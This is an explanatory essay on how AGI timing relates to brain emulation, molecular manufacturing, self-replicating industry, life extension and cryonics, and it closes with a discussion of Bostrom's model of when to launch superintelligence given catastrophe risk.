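Even ten million chips is plausible, since a single site should have the equivalent of that many in 2029 if the record keeps doubling every ten months. But nobody is likely to have a human brain scan to run on them by then. At the first two levels of detail, a lack of laboratory data will probably delay emulation more than a lack of computing power.

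### Whether emulation or AGI comes first

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that emulation would come first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he argued that it needs only good scans, accurate models of each type of cell, and cheap computing, so nobody has to discover how thinking works. Writing intelligent software seemed to require that discovery, and progress was slow. AI researchers he had asked typically said that their own specialities had come 5–10% of the way to human ability in 20 years, which implied centuries more work.

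His case depends on being able to copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom compare this to a computer running a program written for an older machine by imitating that machine's basic operations. The engineers don't need to know what the program is for. A brain emulator would likewise need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but not a theory of intelligence.

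One reply is that people can't copy a brain without learning a lot about it. They have to find out which details matter, and they can't test a model without knowing what its circuits should do. Long before they can copy a whole person, they might use this partial knowledge to build an AI that doesn't resemble any particular person. Another reply is that AI developers might reach AGI without further help from neuroscience.

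AI's progress since 2020 has favoured the second reply. Developers made language models far more capable mainly by scaling up their training, and they understand little of how the resulting networks work. Hanson was right that engineers can build a capable mind without understanding it, but this is also true of AI, so emulation lost the advantage he had claimed for it. The fly model supports his premise about copying, but a fly's brain is far simpler than a person's. The idea that partial knowledge of brains would produce AGI remains largely untested, because AI developers haven't needed it.

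*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work, and that they could mature before AGI only under a global moratorium on AGI.

The second claim is safer because it depends only on timing. If AI development stopped for several decades while brain research continued, emulation could arrive before AGI. A pause of a few months would make no difference.

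*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that an emulated person counts as a kind of AGI. If so, emulation can't come before AGI, and the only question is which kind of AGI comes first.

### Surveys of neuroscientists and of researchers on digital minds

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What Are Memories Made Of?* (2025). The median respondent expected an emulation of the roundworm by about 2045, a mouse by about 2065 and a human by about 2125. The median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain's structure holds enough information for a successful emulation was around 40%.

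These dates are hard to reconcile with the estimate of three to eight years for the fly, whose nervous system is hundreds of times larger than the worm's. People working on emulation may be more optimistic about their own field, and the two groups probably have different standards of success. The 2125 date is most useful as a rough estimate of when human emulation might arrive without AGI, although the respondents may have allowed for some help from AI.

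Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked about digital minds, a broader category than brain emulations. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, including conscious AI, and counted only those that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a person. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and seven professional forecasters.

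| Event | Median chance |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone creates one by 2030 | 20% |
| By 2040 | 40% |
| By 2050 | 50% |
| By 2100 | 65% |
| Someone creates one at any time | 73% |
| The first one comes before AGI | 27.5% |

The respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system. Several expected AGI soon and emulation much later, and some thought AGI would make digital minds far easier to create. One respondent observed that until large language models appeared, people had expected digital minds to arrive before AGI, and wondered whether the change was justified or whether people had raised their standard for consciousness each time AI improved.

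The sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. For 2040, the median chance was about 50% among both digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to be conclusive, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on the overall 40%. Caviola and Saad also cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050.

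Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, respondents' median estimate was that digital minds would together match the capacity for welfare of a billion people within five years and a trillion within ten. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a billion minds would need a billion of today's AI chips, at least 37 times as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025. A trillion minds would need 10²⁷ FLOP/s, unless better algorithms reduced the computation each mind needed.

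### Simulating all of human history

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Nick Bostrom gave a rough estimate of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for simulating the mental life of everyone who has ever lived. His inputs were 100 billion people, 50 years each and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second per person, which multiply to about ten times that estimate.

These people would be simulated rather than emulated, because nobody can scan the brains of the long dead, so the programmer would have to invent minds that fit the historical record. Bostrom assumed that simulating their surroundings would add little computation, since a computer could fill in distant or microscopic details only when someone looked at them. For his range, he also assumed that each brain needs no more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each needed 10²², as in an electrophysiological model, the total would be about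 10⁴² operations.

AGI needs far less computation because a developer has to train only one model. Bostrom's lower figure is 5,000 times the largest training run that Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, and his upper figure is five million times. A data centre with 200,000 of today's chips would need about 160,000 years to reach the lower figure.

The power needed is equally out of reach. Performing 10³³ operations with the same efficiency and in the same time as Epoch AI's 6-gigawatt run for 2030 would take 30,000 gigawatts, about one and a half times the rate at which the world now uses energy. The upper figure would take roughly a sixth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Running the smaller simulation for a hundred times as long would cut its power needs to 300 gigawatts.

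Bostrom cited an estimate that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, enough to simulate human history in a millionth of a second even by his upper figure. A 10²⁷ FLOP/s computer, which could run the trillion digital minds in Caviola and Saad's survey, would take between 12 days and 32 years. Building either machine would require an industry far larger than today's chip factories and power stations, so AGI could arrive long before anyone was able to simulate human history.

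## Molecular manufacturing and self-replicating industry

An industry large enough to simulate human history would have to build most of its own machines, because there aren't enough people to build them. K. Eric Drexler proposed doing this with machines the size of molecules, which nobody has made yet. Other writers expect AGI to do it with ordinary robots and factories, an approach that needs no new physics.

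### What Drexler proposed

Drexler set out the idea of molecular manufacturing in 1981. In 1986 he used the name "assembler" for a device that could bond atoms in almost any stable pattern, as the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* recounts. He worked through the engineering in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and by 2004 he was promoting desktop "nanofactories" instead of microscopic machines that copy themselves.

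In a nanofactory, conveyors would carry small reactive molecules to tiny positioning devices. Each device would press a molecule against a chosen point on the workpiece to form one particular bond, a process called mechanosynthesis. Larger devices would then join the resulting parts into bigger ones, up to a product someone could hold. The machinery would be fast because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often. Drexler expected each device to perform about a million operations a second.

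Even at that speed, a single device would be too slow to be useful. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms, so a device that placed two at a time would need 800 million years to assemble one gram. Making a gram in an hour would take seven trillion devices. Nobody could build that many one by one, so the early devices would have to build the rest.

Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, sets a threshold for a factory that would matter to the world. It must make its own weight in products in three days or less, for at most $1,000 a kilogram. If a one-kilogram factory and its copies made only more factories at that rate, together they would weigh about a million tonnes after 90 days.

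The first such factory is hard to build. Drexler's 2003 plan started with self-assembly, in which molecules in a liquid stick together by themselves. Chemists would use it to make simple molecular machines, then use those machines to gain some control over where reactions happen, which would let them build better machines. Every generation needs a design, a control system and a way to catch errors, and the early ones would have few buyers. Snodin guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take more than 300 years, which is why many people expect molecular manufacturing only after AGI can supply a large workforce of designers.

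### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which he and Drexler argued about whether they could be built.

Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes do precise chemistry without them, as do ribosomes, the machines that make proteins in cells, because neighbouring atoms in a molecule already hold each other in place.

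Smalley then argued that enzymes work only in water, where silicon crystals, steel and most other materials of modern technology cannot be made. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that holding the molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that engineers could choose a different reaction when one failed. In the last letter, Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

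Drexler had the stronger argument about whether assemblers need fingers, since ribosomes build proteins without them. But ribosomes don't show that a fast factory could work in a vacuum, and neither he nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle how many reactions would work without water.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reached a similar view. The council, which advises the American government, found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency of the machines he described. Building them would take tools that did not exist, and calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. The council compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Rockets have since reached space but nobody has built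 a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Drexler's machines can be built. The council recommended funding experiments.

### Placing atoms in 2026

Twenty years later, some of those experiments have been done. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa attached pairs of carbon atoms to silicon at chosen sites. The team used an inverted scanning tunnelling microscope. A normal one senses a surface through a tiny current to a sharp tip. In the inverted version, a silicon chip with a flat end hangs over a surface dotted with upright molecules, and each molecule serves as both tip and tool.

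A voltage pulse first knocks two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to react. A higher voltage strips an iodine atom from one of the upright molecules and exposes a pair of carbon atoms at its top. The team then turns the voltage off and repeatedly moves the chip towards the molecule and back, going 50 picometres closer each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. Once the carbon pair bonds to the silicon, pulling the chip back breaks the pair's link to the old molecule.

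This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, and built two such chains side by side. The last of the four steps in that sequence succeeded 84% of the time. Their largest pattern has 18 carbon atoms.

The team used no water and no enzyme, so these results count against Smalley's claim that mechanical pushing would usually give the wrong reaction. They don't refute his claim about the short list, because the company has published only a few reactions, including the removal of silicon atoms described in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), and so far its tools move only straight up and down during a reaction. Replication by an independent laboratory would be valuable because two of the scientists involved, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, have argued for mechanosynthesis for more than two decades,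 according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

A factory would also need far lower error rates. The chance of completing all four steps of the eight-atom structure without a mistake is about 70%. To build an object with a million placements correctly half the time, a machine would need an error rate of 0.7 per million, about 100,000 times lower than the team's 7%. The rate could be higher if the machine could find and repair its mistakes, as practical manufacturing systems do. The experiments also took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the team took a new image after each small movement, which is far slower than a million operations a second.

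The alternative is to start from proteins, as Drexler suggested. Biology already supplies moving parts, and by 2006 researchers had modified a rotating protein so that zinc stopped it and removing the zinc restarted it. Snodin thought this route more promising than scanning microscopes, and noted that AI was already helping through AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. But in 2022 nobody had used a protein structure to hold parts in position for assembly. He also thought that if the technology turned out to be easier than it seemed, the most likely reason would be surprisingly quick progress with microscopes, so the Ottawa results are a reason to move his estimates somewhat earlier.

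### Forecasts with and without advanced AI

Snodin's estimates are unusual because they separate the two routes. He gave a 1–2% chance that advanced nanotechnology, which includes molecular manufacturing and anything of similar power, would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI coming first. For the route through AI he multiplied three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (the technology is possible) × 40% (AI develops it before 2040) = 3%

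The routes together give 4–5%, about two-thirds of which depends on AI. If the technology is possible, his median date is 2110. He also cites Robin Hanson's 2013 guess of 100 to 300 years.

The 16% now looks low. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, which would put the AI route at 4%. 80,000 Hours gave transformative AI about a 70% chance of arriving before 2036 if there is no major pause, which would put the AI route at 14%. The route without AI would shrink, because the world would be less likely to go that long without transformative AI, so well over 90% of the total would depend on AI.

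These figures rest on guesses, and Snodin called his own "very made up". His estimate of the probability that the technology is possible ranged from 20% to 70%, and that range alone could move the 14% to anywhere from 6% to 20%. The 40% is no more certain. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* repeats his 4–5% without adding an independent estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little agreement on whether the technology was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato complained in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) that older, speculative papers still dominated the field.

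The dependence could also run the other way. Nanotechnology that arrived first could make much more powerful computers, and so bring AGI forward.

### Factories that build factories

Ordinary robots avoid most of this uncertainty, because everyone agrees that robots and factories are possible. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe three stages of growth once AI can do all cognitive work:

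- AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers, and the whole system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year.
- Nanotechnology takes over, with much faster copying.

An economy can't grow this way today because new factories would have no workers. About four-fifths of what the United States produces goes to consumption, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make workers, the economy could put most of its output into growth.

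In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast industry could grow with robots in place of workers and no new inventions. He uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment each one owns, to calculate the fastest rate at which all of them could expand together. Output would double about once a year, or in "well under two years" after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

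Robots would be a small part of the cost. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the number of robots could double in months even if the robots' earnings were the only funding for new ones.

Machine tools would be scarce at first, since today's economy makes few of the machines that make robots. Electricity would also grow slowly, with Binder expecting generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Minerals matter less, because mining is only about 1% of output, so even large price rises would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels altogether would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

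Binder's method has a good record over short periods. Its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it in 1945 to predict American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast covered five years of growth in an economy whose structure changed little. Ten doublings would multiply every industry by about a thousand, and the 2017 tables can't show which supplies would run short along the way.

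Both estimates also assume that AGI can control robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* gives an example in which AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after 92. The gap is this long because the example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work, and that computing power grows about 22% a year. If it grew 2.5x a year, as the world's stock of AI chips recently has, the gap would fall from 81 years to 18. The example also implies that replacing one manual worker takes nearly 300 times the computing power Carlsmith estimates for the entire brain, which controls the hands as well. Physical work may well be automated later than office work, but the example is weak evidence for a lag of decades.

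### From a million robots to ten billion

Growing from one million robots to ten billion, which is more than one for every person alive, is a 10,000-fold increase. That takes 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000).

| Doubling time | Assumption | Time to reach ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Fastest growth under discussion | 3 months |
| 1 year | Nearly all output goes to growth | 13 years |
| 20 months | Half of output goes to growth | 22 years |
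| 2 years | No fossil fuels | 27 years |
| 3 years | Further delays | 40 years |

Most of the building happens at the end. With a doubling time of one year, factories make five billion robots in the final year, more than fifty times the world's current annual car production. If electricity determined the pace, the buildup would take 17 years instead of 13, because the first two doublings would be slow.

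The one-week doubling time comes from Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, which discusses the case for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under two days. Energy limits make this hard for industry to match. If a solar panel takes a year to return the energy used to make it, an economy that spends all its energy on more panels doubles in eight months at best. Weekly doubling would need panels that repay their energy in ten days. Duckweed can grow that fast on sunlight, but it produces only more duckweed. One reader of *The industrial explosion* suggested merging fast-breeding, fly-sized creatures into large living robots, but nobody knows how to design such robots.

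### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that humanity could build a Dyson sphere, a vast set of collectors that captures the Sun's light, and use its power to launch self-copying probes at other galaxies. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate objects with magnets, would replace rockets for the launches. According to a forum summary, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, the launches would need only six hours of the Sun's output.

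That is about 13 billion years' worth of energy at humanity's present rate of use. Going from today's energy use to the Sun's full output requires 44 doublings, or 44 years at one doubling a year and 132 years at one every three years. After 13 doublings, industry would be using as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the rest of the growth would have to happen in space.

The paper's abstract lists "improved automation" among its assumptions, and two of the steps seem to need AGI or something close to it. People could not supervise every machine building a Dyson sphere. A probe that reaches another galaxy has to find materials, repair itself and build copies without help from Earth, because a message would take millions of years to arrive. Bacteria copy themselves without intelligence, but evolution fitted them to their surroundings over billions of years. Human engineers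 could design the probe without AGI, though more slowly, and the launch needs energy and precise machinery more than intelligence.

Armstrong and Sandberg call the project relatively simple for a civilisation that already spans the stars. If so, civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now, but there is no sign that any did. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes astronomer David Kipping's simpler model of the same puzzle, based on how often galaxies start sending probes, how fast the probes travel and when the first ones set out. The lack of any sign may mean that civilisations are very rare, or that one of the steps is much harder than it looks. The second possibility is a small reason to doubt the whole plan.

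### Whether simulation can replace experiments

Some people expect a superintelligence to build an assembler almost at once. A play-money prediction market, *After a superintelligent AI is created, how long will it take*, gives a 51% chance that this will take six to twelve months and a 30% chance that it will take more than two years. So few people traded on it that the prices show little more than the range of opinion.

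The case for a short wait is that a superintelligence could test designs on a computer. Drexler's later machines would be stiff and dry, so their behaviour would be easier to calculate than that of a protein in water. The Ottawa experiments give this some support, because simulations predicted the arrangement of the carbon pair that the team saw.

Simulation was less useful for explaining the failures. In nine of 351 attempts, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip instead of leaving its carbon there. Cowie and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the molecule bends, the hydrogen tunnels across the gap, or the chip is slightly out of position. A better model might identify the cause, but it would need measurements of the real chip and molecule as inputs. The early machines are also the hardest to simulate, and nobody can build the later ones without them.

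Suppose a nanofactory is 20 generations of tools away, and each generation takes three attempts of four months each. The work would take 20 years. If perfect simulation made every first attempt succeed, it would still take almost seven, so better simulation alone wouldn't be enough to finish in one year. A superintelligence would also have to build and test each generation in about 18 days or find a route with far fewer generations, and it might manage either.

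Robot factories depend less on this question, since engineers already know how to build them. A superintelligence could plan the work better and design machines that are quicker to make, but the first doublings would still be limited by the time it takes to build power stations and machine tools.

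## Life extension and revival after cryonics

A treatment for ageing could be developed without nanofactories or robot workers, but biologists would still have to wait to see whether people who took it lived longer. People who die before it arrives can hope only for cryonics, which depends on later technologies to revive them and on an organisation to keep them frozen until then. Earlier AGI could shorten both waits, so people have tried to calculate how much risk is worth accepting to get it sooner.

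### Longevity escape velocity

Ynetnews defines longevity escape velocity as the point at which medicine adds at least one year of healthy life for every year that passes. From then on, the time people have left stops shrinking. Suppose a 60-year-old can expect 25 more years with today's medicine, and progress adds g years to her life expectancy each year. After t years,

years left = 25 − (1 − g) × t

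If g is 0.2, she has 17 years left at age 70 and none left at 91. If g reaches 1 before then, her remaining time stops shrinking, and if g rises above 1, it grows. She could still die in an accident or from an infection.

Ray Kurzweil said in 2024 that "diligent" people would reach this point by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter that shares its title with an essay by Dario Amodei. Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) reports that by June 2026 his date was 2032. In 2021 the biologist Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea, gave even odds of reaching it by 2036. Kurzweil's record on this subject is poor. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40, which didn't happen.

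### Doubling the lifespan

In that essay, Amodei suggests that his "compressed 21st century" could double the human lifespan to about 150. He argues that this would continue a trend, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. But much of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths, which are now rare in rich countries.

Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined some of the world's longest-lived populations between 1990 and 2019. Average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). The gains were slowing. The study estimated that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*. Olshansky told TIME in 2024 that he and his colleagues had, in 1990, predicted such a slowdown.

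The slowdown occurs because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Halving that risk at every age would give people the risk of someone eight years younger, so it would add only about eight years of life. Going from 80 years to 160 this way would take ten halvings, or a thousandfold cut in death rates. Slowing ageing itself would add far more years. If the risk doubled every 16 years from age 20 onwards, someone who would have died at 80 could expect to live to about 124.

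Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension unlikely unless medicine can slow ageing considerably. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* replies that companies are now trying to do that, although no such therapy is yet in wide use. The 1990–2019 data undermines Amodei's appeal to the trend, but it can't be used to predict what AI might discover about ageing.

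### From an idea to a treatment

A new drug takes about 12 years to develop. The times below are round figures for an ordinary drug.

| Stage | What happens | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Biologists find a molecule in the body that affects the disease | 1 |
| Candidate | Chemists design a drug and test it in cells and animals | 4 |
| Phase 1 | Tens of volunteers take it, mainly to check its safety | 1 |
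| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to find the dose and signs of benefit | 2 |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 3 |
| Review | A regulator examines the results | 1 |

AI has shortened mainly the first two stages. One of the best-documented examples is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and says it got from target to molecule in about 18 months. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short.

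If AI cut the first two stages of drug development from five years to one, the whole process would still take eight years. AI could save more time by choosing drugs that work. About one in ten drugs that enter trials wins approval, so a batch of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one success. If the approval rate were one in two, the chance would be 99.9%.

Trials can also go faster. In 2020 the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months to get from the virus's genome to authorisation, because companies overlapped the trial phases and governments paid in advance. But that speed also depended on so many people catching the virus that researchers could tell within months whether a vaccine worked.

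Treatments for ageing take much longer to test. To detect a drug that cuts deaths by a fifth, a standard trial has to record about 630 deaths. If 1.5% of healthy 65-year-olds die each year, the trial would have to follow more than 9,000 of them for five years. A larger trial would reach 630 deaths sooner, but a drug that slows ageing takes time to affect the death rate. Even one that halved the rate of ageing would lower the death rate by only 4% after a year, 19% after five years and 35% after ten.

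A drug that repaired existing damage might show results sooner. Researchers could also measure ageing through chemical changes in blood or DNA instead of waiting for deaths. They would first have to show that changing those measurements makes people live longer, which takes years of follow-up. AGI could probably save the most time here, because it could find better measurements in data that researchers have already collected.

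### What revival depends on

Cryonics providers replace much of the water in the body or brain with chemicals that limit ice damage, then store it in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Revival needs all of the following:

- the preserved brain still holds what made the person who they were;
- the organisation keeps it cold for as long as necessary;
- someone develops molecular repair or brain emulation that works on it;
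- whoever has that technology is willing to use it.

The neuroscientists surveyed about brain emulation gave a median chance of around 40% that a preserved brain holds enough information to emulate it. The chance may be lower for real patients, because some reach the preservation team hours or days after their hearts stop. Storage can also fail. Most of the people frozen in the late 1960s and early 1970s thawed after relatives or organisations ran out of money. Today's providers are better funded, but none has operated for a century.

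If storage has a constant chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts is (1 − yearly risk) raised to the power of the number of years.

| Years in storage | 0.2% yearly risk | 1% yearly risk | 3% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 82% | 54% |
| 50 | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| 100 | 82% | 37% | 5% |

The same neuroscientists' median date for human brain emulation was about 2125, so someone who died today might wait a century. If storage has a 1% risk of failing each year, the chance that it lasts a century is 37%. If AGI made revival possible in 20 years instead, the chance that storage lasts long enough would rise to 82%, even if nothing else changed.

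Suppose there is a 40% chance that preservation is good enough, a 50% chance that the repair technology works and a 70% chance that somebody uses it. If storage has a 1% risk of failing each year, the chance of revival is 11% after 20 years, 8% after 50 and 5% after 100. In this calculation, only the chance that storage lasts depends on the length of the wait. In practice, an earlier AGI might also change the other probabilities, for example by making revival cheap enough that more people would pay for it.

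### When haste cancels the gain

An AGI catastrophe would end a frozen person's chances along with everyone else's. If catastrophe is equally likely whenever AGI arrives, it lowers every figure by the same proportion and early AGI is still better. But if developers reach AGI sooner by taking less care, the extra risk offsets the gain. At a 1% yearly storage risk, the most extra risk a frozen person should accept is

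1 − 0.99^(years saved)

Reaching AGI ten years sooner justifies up to 10% extra risk of catastrophe, 30 years sooner justifies up to 26%, and 80 years sooner justifies up to 55%. With safer storage, at a 0.2% annual risk of loss, ten years justifies only 2%, so someone whose storage is secure has little reason to want AGI sooner.

### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks the same question for people who are still alive. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", because 170,000 people die every day without it. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for another paper.

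He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The high figure doesn't require confidence in radical life extension, however. With a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 60, the average is 194 years and the limit is still 79%.

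Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting a year lets more people die of ordinary causes. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
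|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and safety research moves at an intermediate speed. Waiting is pointless if the research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

In a more detailed version, safety improves fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system. If AGI is five years away and the risk, now 20%, falls by 10% a year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives is under four months. If the risk is now 50%, the best pause is 16 months. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the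 work into secret military programmes or by never ending.

The best time to launch differs widely from person to person. By the same method, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, an 85-year-old with a 10% yearly chance of dying should want to launch at once, while a healthy 30-year-old should want to wait about two decades. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose.

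### Problems with the calculation

Bostrom's model assumes that treatments work as soon as superintelligence launches, though he writes elsewhere in the paper that clinical trials would delay the medical benefits of near-AGI systems. If treatments took ten years to arrive after the launch and people kept dying at today's rate until then, the highest acceptable risk in his simplest comparison would fall only from 97% to 96%.

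The death rate he assumes matters much more. At 1/40 a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to only 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. Most living people are young and will die decades from now. If the yearly death rate rises to 0.9% over the next decade as today's population ages, and a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is nine or ten years, not eight months. The correction is smaller if life after AGI is twice as good and people discount future years by 3% a year. In that case, the best wait rises from zero to a little over two years.

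In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's premises, pointing out that Bostrom leaves out future generations and never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to live to 1,000, and fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's numbers literally.

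Readers of the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* raised related objections in the comments. One argued that the conclusion follows almost automatically if only living people count and only AI can save them, and that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view as a whole, but that its implications are worth working out. He noted that voters and governments also care far more about living people than about distant generations. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it doesn't make the results a guide to policy, and Bostrom writes in the paper that they don't support any particular policy.

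*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Damon Binder posted in 2021, suggests how much the acceptable risk depends on one's moral view. It found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Other commenters noted that Bostrom treats death as the worst outcome, but a few people who controlled superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such servitude is at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower.

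One commenter complained that Bostrom gives no probability that biotechnology will extend life without superintelligence, and treats the possibility only as a variation on his main model. Bostrom agrees that it would change the answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with about the same risk of dying as they now face in ten years.

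### Ageing research and cryonics under short and long timelines

Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to fund slow human studies than early drug discovery, which AGI would probably take over. One such study would follow people for ten years to find out whether a blood test predicts how long treated people live.

If AGI is 40 years away, most people now over 60 will die before it arrives, and conventional research on ageing is their main hope of a longer life. This research also needs funding at every stage. The argument against funding it is that progress has been slow and may stay slow until AI improves. A donor who thinks catastrophe is the main obstacle to a long life might do more good by funding AI safety, though effective ageing treatments would make it easier for society to wait for safer AI.

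The value of cryonics depends on the customer's age as well as the date AGI arrives. The table assumes that revival and treatments for ageing arrive in the same year, and that storage has a 1% risk of failing each year.

| | Both arrive in 2045 | Both arrive in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, would otherwise die in 2066 | No storage needed | 34 years, 71% chance that storage lasts |
| Aged 80, would otherwise die in 2035 | 10 years, 90% | 65 years, 52% |

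If AGI arrives soon, cryonics is mostly useful to the old and the seriously ill, and for a healthy 40-year-old it is insurance against an early death. If AGI takes much longer, almost everyone alive today would need cryonics, but longer storage is more likely to fail. Prices range from about $30,000 to more than $200,000, and many customers pay through life insurance, which is cheaper for the young.

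One of Bostrom's commenters argued that cryonics is a better option than rushing to superintelligence because cryonics endangers nobody else. Bostrom replied that there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone signs up. Even for those who do, a low chance of revival only slightly reduces the risk of death from delaying superintelligence. With an 8% chance of revival, a 2.5% yearly risk of permanent death becomes 2.3%.

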